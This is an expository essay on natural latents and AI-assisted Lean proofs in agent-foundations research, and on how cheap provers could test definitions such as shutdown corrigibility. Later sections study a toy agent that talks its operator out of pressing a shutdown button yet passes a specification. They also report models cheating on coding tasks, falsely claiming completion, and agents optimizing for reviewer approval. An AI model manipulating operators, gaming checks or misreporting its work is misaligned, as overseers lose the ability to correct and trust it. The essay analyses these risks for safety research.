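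They had a practical reason to want the conjecture to be true. In a March 2025 version of their paper, they asked when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed in terms of" another's, which they took to allow random functions. According to *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025), allowing random functions forced them to add an awkward assumption to nearly every theorem. Using only ordinary functions would remove the assumption, but random functions better fit the beliefs of real reasoners, and the restriction might mean "assuming our way out of reality". If the conjecture was true, the theory would lose little from the restriction.

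### The 2025 proof and its invalid step

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the existence of a stochastic natural latent implies the existence of a deterministic one. Four months later they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and closed the bounty. They expected the result to underlie nearly all their later work on natural latents, and planned to largely abandon the stochastic version.

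The proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* began by resampling the latent, which means discarding the original value of Λ and drawing a new one from its distribution given X₂. The new latent meets one redundancy condition perfectly. The proof bounded its error on the other condition at nine times the original error.

That proof reduced the problem to very small errors by replacing the latent with one that is usually blank and only occasionally shows the true value, which shrinks every error by the same factor. It then used a standard small-error approximation that turns differences between probability distributions into ordinary geometric distances.

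Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the approximation doesn't apply, because it requires the *ratio* of the two probabilities to be near 1. If probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 shrink to 0.0002 and 0.0001, the difference between them becomes tiny, but one is still twice the other.

They also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. Further work produced cases where it grows without limit, so no larger constant could make the step valid. Both pairs of researchers had already seen such cases in their numerical experiments and taken them for rounding errors. One of the two who found the flaw spent a day looking for a bug in his code before he began to doubt the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

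A proof assistant would have caught this mistake immediately, because its kernel would have rejected the approximation. The flaw refuted only the resampling step, so the conjecture might still be true. Harwood and Gillen kept looking for a proof or a counterexample and reported what they found in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

Suppose two sensors each show 0 or 1 with equal probability and disagree 11% of the time. They share half a bit of information. A constant latent has an error of 0.5, all of it in mediation. A latent that copies the first sensor also has an error of 0.5, because the second sensor leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the first. A stochastic latent can have a lower total error. If both sensors are noisy readings of one hidden bit, each wrong about 6% of the time, using that bit as the latent gives a total error of about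 0.36.

For pairs of two-valued variables, the best deterministic error they could find was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic error. For three-valued variables, the reliable searches gave a ratio of about 1.79. They had almost proved the conjecture for two-valued variables that are each evenly split, but had no promising method for the general case. A commenter showed that constants and copies are not enough in the general case, using two strings of random bits whose first halves are identical. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, while a constant and a copy of either string each have an error as large as the shared half.

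### Changing the measure of error

Meanwhile, Lorell had fixed the resampling step by measuring errors differently. All the errors above are forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is the average number of extra bits needed to record those outcomes with a code designed for Q.

Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their equal mixture. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence doesn't, so the proof can bound the distance between two distributions by adding up the distances between intermediate ones. With errors measured this way, each of the resampled latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the original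 errors.

The measure of error is part of the definition because almost every natural latent of interest is approximate. The same latents are perfect under both measures, but which of two imperfect latents is better can depend on the measure, and so can whether an imperfect one is good enough to count.

With the KL divergence, the redundancy error in the deterministic definition is the number of bits of the latent that the observations leave undetermined. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed one bit, so it hardly distinguishes a latent with 10 undetermined bits from one with 50. A commenter on Lorell's post defended the KL divergence on similar grounds, arguing that minds should prefer models that predict and compress well, and that the KL divergence measures how much worse a wrong model does at both.

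Lorell called the Jensen–Shannon divergence somewhat ad hoc by comparison and did not know whether to switch the whole theory to it. He wanted a principled reason for whichever measure the theory used. Without one, adopting the Jensen–Shannon divergence would have meant choosing a definition because it made a proof work.

### Two answers in 2026

The first bounty problem resolved in 2026 was a companion conjecture from May 2025 about redundant variables, or redunds, which need to meet only the redundancy conditions. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that any two observables have a maximal redund, which contains approximately all the information about the observables that any other redund contains. This is easy to show in the exact case. One groups the values of X₁ and X₂ that can occur together, directly or through a chain of other values, and the group's label is the maximal redund. For the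 factory's dice, the groups are the odd numbers and the even numbers.

A commenter on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* had soon sketched how the approximate version might fail. Take a fair coin and a copy of it that is wrong 1% of the time. A variable equal to the first coin is a redund with an error of about 0.08 bits. With 1,000 independent pairs, there are 1,000 such redunds. A variable that contains all of them has an error of about 81 bits, but the maximal redund is supposed to have a small error. The sketch was incomplete because the commenter hadn't proved that no cleverer summary avoids this accumulation.

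In 2026 Grisha Pochuev produced a full counterexample, relying heavily on language models and Lean. Wentworth found it fairly readable, was mostly convinced, and judged it worth $300 of the $500 prize.

On 11 August, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell published a Lean proof of the original conjecture. The proof uses the KL divergence again. The theorem is that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic function of them has total deterministic error at most C times the total stochastic error of any latent. The proof gave C = 1,771. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had thought they could prove it with C = 9.

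Lorell considered the proof unfit to write out in prose and had not gone through its internals carefully. Wentworth had not looked at it at all and assumed it worked. He was about 80% confident that both problems were now resolved.

With a Lean proof, though, people most need to read the statement, and the statement was checked better. One commenter had a team of AI models look for loopholes and compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, and they found nothing wrong. That alone would be weak evidence, but another researcher had written his own formalization of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement. He connected Lorell's proof to it with a small amount of extra code and ran the result through comparator, the tool that confirms a proof proves a separately trusted statement. Two people had independently translated the conjecture into Lean, and the same proof established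 both translations. A third person had spent about two weeks getting Claude Fable to prove a similar result and another week trying to have it formalized. He gave up because the model kept finding and repairing flaws, and he couldn't tell how much of the argument was sound.

The checking was less reliable for an extension to more than two observables. Its author, who relied mainly on GPT-5.6, wrote that he had examined the definitions and was happy with them. When someone asked about the error measure, he noticed that his theorem covered only a weaker kind of natural latent, recoverable from all but one of the observables rather than from any single observable. He has since added bounds for both kinds.

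Other contributors, also using AI systems, soon reduced the constant from 1,771 to 698, then 517, then 96. One of them later combined several people's work into a single Lean proof with a constant below 7. Lorell's experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.84, in line with Harwood and Gillen's searches. By looking for distributions that force the constant to be large, contributors raised the lower limit to 1.96 and then past 2, although the last step rests on a computer calculation outside Lean. The true constant therefore appears to lie between 2 and 7. The searches on small variables had correctly indicated that the conjecture was true but underestimated the constant, which fits Harwood and Gillen's warning that larger variables might behave worse and were hard to search.

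### Does an ugly proof point to a bad conjecture?

A reader asked Lorell why such a simple statement had no simple proof, and suggested two possible explanations. The field might be missing an intermediate theory in which the proof could be stated briefly, or the conjecture might be unnatural, so that only an equally contrived argument could prove it. Lorell had no idea which was right. He wanted first to bring the constant closer to the value he expected, and then to find a simpler proof, which he hoped would be informative. He also said he would very much like a proof that constructs the deterministic latent.

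Another contributor argued that the size of the constant matters for this. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably makes little use of the problem's structure, whereas proving a nearly exact bound would require using it.

There is some evidence that the exact form of the conjecture matters. The conjecture adds the three errors together. One contributor wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error is no worse than the stochastic latent's and its redundancy error is only a constant factor larger. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which the contributor accepted. It uses the two sensors that disagree 11% of the time and a stochastic latent that shows the first sensor's reading 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.495 and a redundancy error of 0.005. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5,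 slightly above the 0.495 allowed. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.5, which is a hundred times the stochastic latent's.

So the theorem holds for the sum but fails for this stricter comparison. The counterexample doesn't make the sum a bad choice, since it relies on a difference of 0.005 bits, which is too small to matter. But the sum also gives mediation and redundancy equal weight, which the idea of a shared concept doesn't require.

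The ugliness of the first proof is weak evidence for either diagnosis. The constant fell from 1,771 to below 7 in less than two months, so much of the mess came from how the models had searched. So far, the authors have mostly learned that the conjecture is true. They would have learned more from the 2025 proof if it had been valid, because it described what the best latents look like and when their values can be merged. One contributor who worked on the constant said he didn't think the problem was especially important for the wider research programme and had pursued it largely for the challenge.

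### What the proofs changed

Wentworth and Lorell published the translation theorem in *Natural Latents* in September 2025, for deterministic latents. The theorem never depended on the conjecture, so it still held when the flaw was discovered a few weeks later. But for ten months they lost their argument that restricting the theory to deterministic latents excludes nothing important.

The Lean proof restores that argument, but how much it guarantees depends on the constant C in its error bound. In the coin example, the exact bias has a stochastic error of 1.0 bits. With C = 1,771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 1,771 bits, but a constant latent already achieves 3.9 bits. Even C = 7 would give a bound of only 7 bits, although the rounded bias does well. The theorem is informative only where the stochastic error is a small fraction of the information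 that the observables share.

The result is only modest evidence that the definition is adequate. It connects two definitions that Wentworth and Lorell wrote themselves, using the same mediation condition and measure of error, so both could easily contain the same mistake. The agreement between Turing's and Church's definitions was stronger evidence because Turing and Church had started from different ideas. Pochuev's counterexample shows that "everything X₁ and X₂ both reveal" doesn't always correspond to a single variable once small errors are allowed, so that phrase can't serve as a general definition of a shared concept.

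Neither result addresses the most important assumptions. Alice and Bob must give the same probabilities to the observables, which excludes an AI system that predicts the observables better than people do. They must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Suppose someone picks two of the factory's dice independently and rolls each twice. The natural latent depends on how the same four numbers are divided. If X₁ is the first roll of both dice and X₂ the second roll of both, the natural latent is the pair of kinds, say "odd and even". If X₁ is both rolls of the first die and X₂ both rolls of the second, the two parts are independent and the only natural latent is a constant.

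Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many distributions have no good natural latent. They cite evidence from outside mathematics that minds tend to share concepts: children learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks, and separately trained networks develop similar internal representations. This supports the idea that concepts converge, but someone would have to measure the mediation and redundancy errors of actual concepts to find out whether they converge on natural latents.

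### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has similar aims. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) describes both theories as attempts to explain latent variables so clearly that anyone who understands the explanation will agree that latent variables work that way. Eisenstat's theory starts from the length of descriptions and allows many latents at once, each attached to a particular set of observations.

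Describing a set of observations requires reading every latent attached to any of them. The number of bits read is at least the amount of information in those observations. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every set of observations simultaneously.

In the example of two dice and four rolls, condensation attaches the kind of the first die to its two rolls and the kind of the second die to the other two. Each roll also has a private latent that selects one of three faces. Describing a single roll then takes 1 bit for the kind of die and about 1.6 bits for the face, and the total of about 2.6 bits is exactly the information in one roll. If a model instead stored both kinds in one latent attached to all four rolls, describing one roll would take about 3.6 bits, because the description would also include the kind of the other die. Taken as four separate observations, the rolls have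 no natural latent, since no single roll reveals the kind of both dice. Condensation handles them without anyone first choosing how to divide them into two groups.

If two perfect condensations describe the same observations, and each latent is grouped with all the latents attached to larger sets that include its own, then each group in one condensation determines the corresponding group in the other. The uniqueness of natural latents follows as a special case, and an approximate natural latent can be turned into an approximate condensation with at most twice the error. Condensation is therefore closer to a generalization of natural latents than to a competing theory. Eisenstat started from coding costs, and Wentworth and Lorell from translation. The fact that they reached related mathematics counts somewhat in favour of both theories.

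They also share a demanding requirement. In a perfect condensation, every latent must be recoverable from any single observation it is attached to. The kind of die meets this condition because one roll reveals it. A coin's bias doesn't meet it if each toss is a separate observation, and comes close only if someone chooses to group the tosses into large batches.

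## What cheap proofs would change in agent foundations

Lorell needed about a month of experiments with language models to get his proof about natural latents. If getting such a proof comes to take only an afternoon, researchers will be able to run tests of definitions that they now skip because each one takes too long.

### What a prover can do with a definition

Someone who suspects that a definition D admits the wrong things can write down a property E that all the right things should have, then ask a prover for an object that satisfies D but lacks E. Ville did this by hand for von Mises's definition of randomness.

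AI systems seem well suited to such requests. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) observes that language models have solved almost all of their most famous problems by finding an example or a counterexample. He guesses that this is because they know many standard techniques and can fail quickly and often, which suits problems where trying lots of unoriginal ideas eventually works. He thinks people are still better at arguments that depend on a surprising idea. He wrote this in August 2026 and expected it to become outdated quickly. If he is right, a model might well find an example like a robot that satisfies a compliance rule by locking the control room. But the famous results he discusses didn't test definitions, because mathematicians already agreed on those.

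Gowers also repeats advice from Ryan O'Donnell's book on Boolean functions to test any conjecture about them on a few standard functions first. Altair's list of test cases, which includes a ball and a bottle cap, serves the same purpose for definitions of an agent. If proofs were easy to produce, the list could include thousands of systems. A prover could sort them into agents and non-agents under each new definition, and people would need to read only the surprising entries.

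Provers could also vary a theorem's assumptions. Leaving out one or more of the six conditions in Thornley's first theorem gives 63 weaker lists. For each list, a prover could look for a proof that agents that satisfy it still tamper with the button, or for an agent that satisfies it and leaves the button alone. The same search, run on Thorstad's restatement of the theorem, would have exposed the error in its sixth condition. This search would not show which of the agents that leave the button alone are useful.

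A third use is to compare rival definitions, and there is a real example. In the study by Viswanathan and colleagues, the formal definition of how many attention heads a function needs refers to embeddings and weight matrices. GPT-5.6 Sol proved that all of these can be replaced with a sum of simple fractions, one for each head, whose numerators and denominators are linear expressions in the input bits. The number of heads needed is the smallest number of fractions whose sum, plus a constant, is positive exactly when the function's answer is yes.

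The model also compared the number of heads a function needs with an older measure of complexity, the threshold degree, which is the lowest degree of a polynomial that is positive exactly when the answer is yes. The number of heads is never lower than the threshold degree, and the two are equal for every function that depends only on how many bits are 1. The researchers started a separate search that found a function of 128 bits for which they differ, and later work reduced this to ten bits. The smaller example has a threshold degree of 2 but needs at least three heads. It is much easier to inspect because it has only 1,024 possible inputs.

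Finally, a prover could list the consequences of a definition. Nayebi's definition of a working off switch implies that every switch works. The proof is very short, and anyone who saw that consequence could tell that something was wrong without knowing anything about corrigibility. But finding the consequence took a careful reader, since the definition looks reasonable.

### A search through twelve policies

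A small example shows how much such methods can do. An agent first chooses one of Thornley's three actions, Prevent, Leave or Press. If someone then presses the shutdown button, the agent obeys or ignores it. If nobody does, the agent works or idles. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 policies.

A designer requires an agent to obey a button when it is pressed, not to influence the button, and to work if nobody presses it. The designer defines "influence" by a list containing Prevent and Press. The specification looks perfect because only one policy meets all three requirements: leave the button alone, obey it if it is pressed, and otherwise work.

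If we add a fourth action, Talk, in which the agent talks the operator out of pressing the button, there are 16 policies. The designer's list of forbidden actions is unchanged.

| Requirements so far | Policies left, three actions | Policies left, four actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 |
| Obey a pressed button | 6 | 8 |
| Choose neither Prevent nor Press | 2 | 4 |
| Work if nobody presses | 1 | 2 |

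Two policies now pass, and one of them manipulates the operator. The search is useful because it lets a person see the manipulative policy and recognize it. If the designer adds Talk to the list and runs the search again, only the good policy passes.

No search could have added Talk to the list by itself. To see why, replace Talk with Greet, in which the agent says good morning. The formal problem is exactly the same apart from the name. It has four actions, two of which are forbidden, so the search again returns two policies, and this time both are harmless. A method that receives the same formal problem in both cases must give the same answer, but Talk belongs on the list and Greet doesn't. (A language model might guess correctly from the names. It would then be using what it knows about talking and greeting, which is not in the formal problem.)

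The designer could add the chance of a press to the model. Suppose this chance is 0.1 after Prevent, 0.5 after Leave and 0.9 after Press, and a new rule requires the agent's first action to give the same chance as Leave. With only the original three actions, a prover can show that the old and new rules allow the same policies. If the model also includes Talk, which gives a chance of 0.1, and Greet, which gives 0.5, the new rule forbids Talk and allows Greet without anyone having to label either action.

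But the new rule also forbids truthful reports that make a press more likely. Suppose a fifth action, Report, has the agent truthfully tell the operator about a failed sensor, which raises the chance of a press to 0.9. With Prevent, Leave, Press, Talk and Report, there are 20 policies. The old rule allows three that obey and work, including the manipulator. The new rule allows only the agent that keeps quiet about the sensor. Most people would want to allow Report and forbid Talk, but neither rule does both.

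Allowing the agent to change the chance of a press by saying true things, an obvious next attempt, would still let it talk someone out of pressing the button with carefully chosen truths. Each round of this takes a prover almost no time, but the progress comes from somebody thinking of Talk, then of Report, then of selective truths.

The example is also small enough to read in full, which a realistic one wouldn't be. An agent that picks one of four actions 20 times has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. A proof can cover all of them, but if a rule allows two actions at each step, about a million sequences satisfy it, which is too many for anyone to read. The designer has to ask for the worst of them, which requires a formal definition of "worst" as well.

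### Who approves the specification?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a family of approaches to AI safety that depend on this division of labour. Each has three components: a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the button example, the specification is the rule about the chance of a press, and the world model supplies the figures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose the modellers enter 0.5 for Talk because they wrongly assume that operators ignore what the machine tells them. The manipulative policy then gets a valid certificate under a rule that would have excluded it with the correct figure. People therefore have to approve both the specification and the world model, since a mistake in either can allow a manipulative policy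 to be certified.

Critics have mostly focused on other difficulties. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* points to the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, and the implementation. He adds that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. One author of the position paper, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls these the two most substantive critiques he knows of in writing or on record.

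A defender of formal verification, replying under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, relayed a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and believed that this would make many more safety applications possible. The forecast about theorem proving has held up well. But it concerns how hard it is to produce proofs, and the gap Hatfield-Dodds described between the properties people want and the specification is no smaller than before.

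The same defender also argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. This is a good answer for systems, since an engineer may be able to replace a neural network that is too complicated to reason about with a simpler controller that does the same job. But simplifying a definition can change what is proved. If a team finds "doesn't manipulate the operator" too hard to prove and replaces it with "doesn't choose Prevent or Press", the proof becomes easy but no longer shows that the system doesn't manipulate the operator.

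How serious this is depends on what the specification is for. Almost anyone can judge whether "the lift never moves with its doors open" is the right rule for a lift, but nobody has written an equally good rule for the concepts that agent foundations studies.

### How cheap proofs could make definitions worse

A research team with a prover that can attempt many proofs might gradually favour the definitions that yield theorems. Suppose the team considers 100 candidate definitions, of which 10 are adequate. A definition that leaves out the hard part of a concept is usually easier to work with, so suppose the prover obtains the desired safety theorem for 60% of the inadequate definitions and 20% of the adequate ones. The team then has 56 theorems, only two of which use an adequate definition. The share of adequate definitions has fallen from one in ten among all the candidates to one in 28 among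 those with a theorem.

The figures are invented, and the bias could run the other way if good definitions made theorems easier to prove. David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) gives some reason to think they do. Bessis describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He quotes Peter Scholze, who says that he cares most about definitions but that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought, and that finding them takes problems on which progress requires a new concept. On this view, mathematicians discover good definitions by attempting proofs, so more attempts should help.

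But Bessis also explains why that may stop working. Solving a famous conjecture used to be good evidence that someone had found a new concept, because people could rarely solve one any other way. A system that can search by brute force can solve one without a new concept. Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness has the same problem. If a prover can derive a hundred theorems from any definition, having a hundred theorems no longer distinguishes a good one. Preferring the definitions with the shortest proofs would not help either, since it would favor `Harmful`, which is false of every state.

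Bessis thinks AI systems may come to dominate problem-solving long before they are any good at building concepts. His evidence comes from early 2026, before the summer's results. He quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who studied AI solutions to ten research-level questions. Litt found that human authors often develop useful new objects and terms as they write a solution, while the models "usually just plow ahead". Bessis also describes an AI company's 200,000-line Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Specialists in formal mathematics objected that it offered nothing other people could reuse. Bessis cites Alex Kontorovich, who says that turning such a proof into library mathematics takes a great deal of time and often changes the definitions, and sometimes the statement.

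Algorithm design provides similar evidence. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports that a system of AI research agents combined and refined known ideas well but had difficulty producing new concepts. When AI reviewers found a flaw, the system often made a local repair instead of changing direction. In the button example, a local repair would be adding Talk to the list of forbidden actions.

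The other worry is the volume of work to review. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. Proving a theorem is crisp, because experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it. Working out what a result implies about the safety of a real system is fuzzy, and on some fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that AI agents trained to win human approval will make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and that reviewers will be rushed because there will be so much to read.

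They are especially concerned about agents that define their own measures of alignment. A flaw in such a measure carries over to all later research that optimizes for it. A definition of corrigibility is one such measure. Suppose ten theorems support the claim that a design is safe, and each has a 30% chance of resting on an inadequate definition. The chance that all ten rest on inadequate definitions is about six in a million if the definitions are independent, but 30% if the theorems all use the same definition. A reader who sees ten machine-checked theorems may easily assume the chance is closer to six in a million.

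Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about the future, and the direct evidence for it is limited. They cite current models that cheat on impossible coding tasks or falsely claim to have finished them, but a proof checker already catches the mathematical equivalent. They also grant that human research contains undetected errors. Still, agent foundations fits their description well, because it has few experiments that could later expose a bad definition.

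Automation is also starting in areas where success is easy to score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. It chose these problems partly because many have public benchmarks, and contrasts them with tasks where flawed human judgement would miss an agent's errors. This is a sensible way to choose a first project, but if everyone chooses this way, work on definitions will be automated last.

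### Can AI systems judge definitions?

All of this assumes that people remain the only judges of whether a definition fits. AI systems might learn to judge this too, or at least to help.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether it improves a number, and "normal science" by experiments and formal methods. In what he calls conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, and people can only think and argue. His examples include logical induction and attempts by Kenton, Garrabrant and their colleagues to formalize agency. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, since philosophers and futurists disagree persistently, and he worries most about automating this part of alignment research.

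If proofs took little effort, some of agent foundations would move out of that category. Whether a definition implies that every switch works is a question for formal methods. Whether such an implication is acceptable is still a conceptual question, but often a much easier one than whether the definition is right.

Carlsmith is nevertheless hopeful. He plans to start with empirical alignment research, which he expects to be easier to automate because experiments give feedback. He thinks large amounts of it could improve the methods for evaluating everything else. For example, researchers could write subtly bad philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people notice flaws they had missed. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems. In 2025 he already found the best models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates,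 and he later wrote an essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, on why that ability matters.

In the discussion under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter argues that even ordinary science depends on noticing when researchers are measuring something other than what they think. He had found two figures for how long cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both figures. He attributes the difference to an unstated and incorrect assumption behind one of them. Carlsmith takes the point to be that a neurotransmitter may leave the gap between cells well before any cell has reabsorbed it. This is a failure of definitional adequacy in biology. The commenter infers that there will be market pressure to build AI systems that can spot such failures, and Carlsmith agrees.

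The same commenter raises a difficulty that applies directly to definitions. When he asks an AI system whether an analysis is missing something important, he can usually check a gap it names, but he can't check the reply "nope, looks good". In the button example, the designer could check a critic's suggestion of Talk in a minute, but would get almost nothing from being told the list was complete. The commenter says this already happens to him when a model politely fails to mention a basic confusion in his theory.

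Carlsmith replies that, if the AI isn't deliberately withholding ideas, this resembles the problem of getting a system to suggest a better network architecture, which people can then test. The comparison works for proposing definitions but less well for criticizing them, because missing a better architecture means losing some efficiency, whereas a missed flaw in a definition of shutdown may end up in a safety argument. Carlsmith himself notes that evaluation failures in other fields tend to have lower stakes.

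When an AI critic finds no flaw in a definition, that result is more informative if researchers know how often the critic misses flaws. They could measure this by planting a flaw like the one in Nayebi's off switch in each of 50 definitions and counting how many the critic finds. If it finds 45, then finding no flaw in a new definition is some evidence that there is none, provided that real flaws resemble the planted ones.

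Using two critics allows another check, an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws in a large formal project, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second critic found half of the flaws the first one found, so if they work independently, it presumably found about half of all the flaws, and the total is about 30. Together they have found 25, leaving about five. But two copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate of remaining flaws too low. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of correlation, and they too recommend experiments in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another looks for them.

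For now, there is better evidence that AI systems can criticize definitions than that they can propose them. Claude Opus 5's counterexample to the stronger natural-latents conjecture was useful criticism, but a person had written the conjecture. Wentworth's experience also supports this. He and Lorell used to find language models helpful mainly for looking up known results and almost always useless for anything new. In 2026 he reported that models had begun to speed up their work substantially within about four months. Claude Code now writes all the code for his everyday neural network experiments, and models can sometimes produce substantial proofs with the help of Lean. But he still considers Claude's interpretations of results and suggestions for next steps mostly useless.

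Wentworth also avoids using a model in any way where it seems to be thinking with him or for him. He accepts proof search because it doesn't feel like that. The model tries an enormous number of things, and Lean rejects the ones that fail. One reader of his account has a stricter test, whether they could defend the finished work alone at a whiteboard, and admits to almost never passing it.
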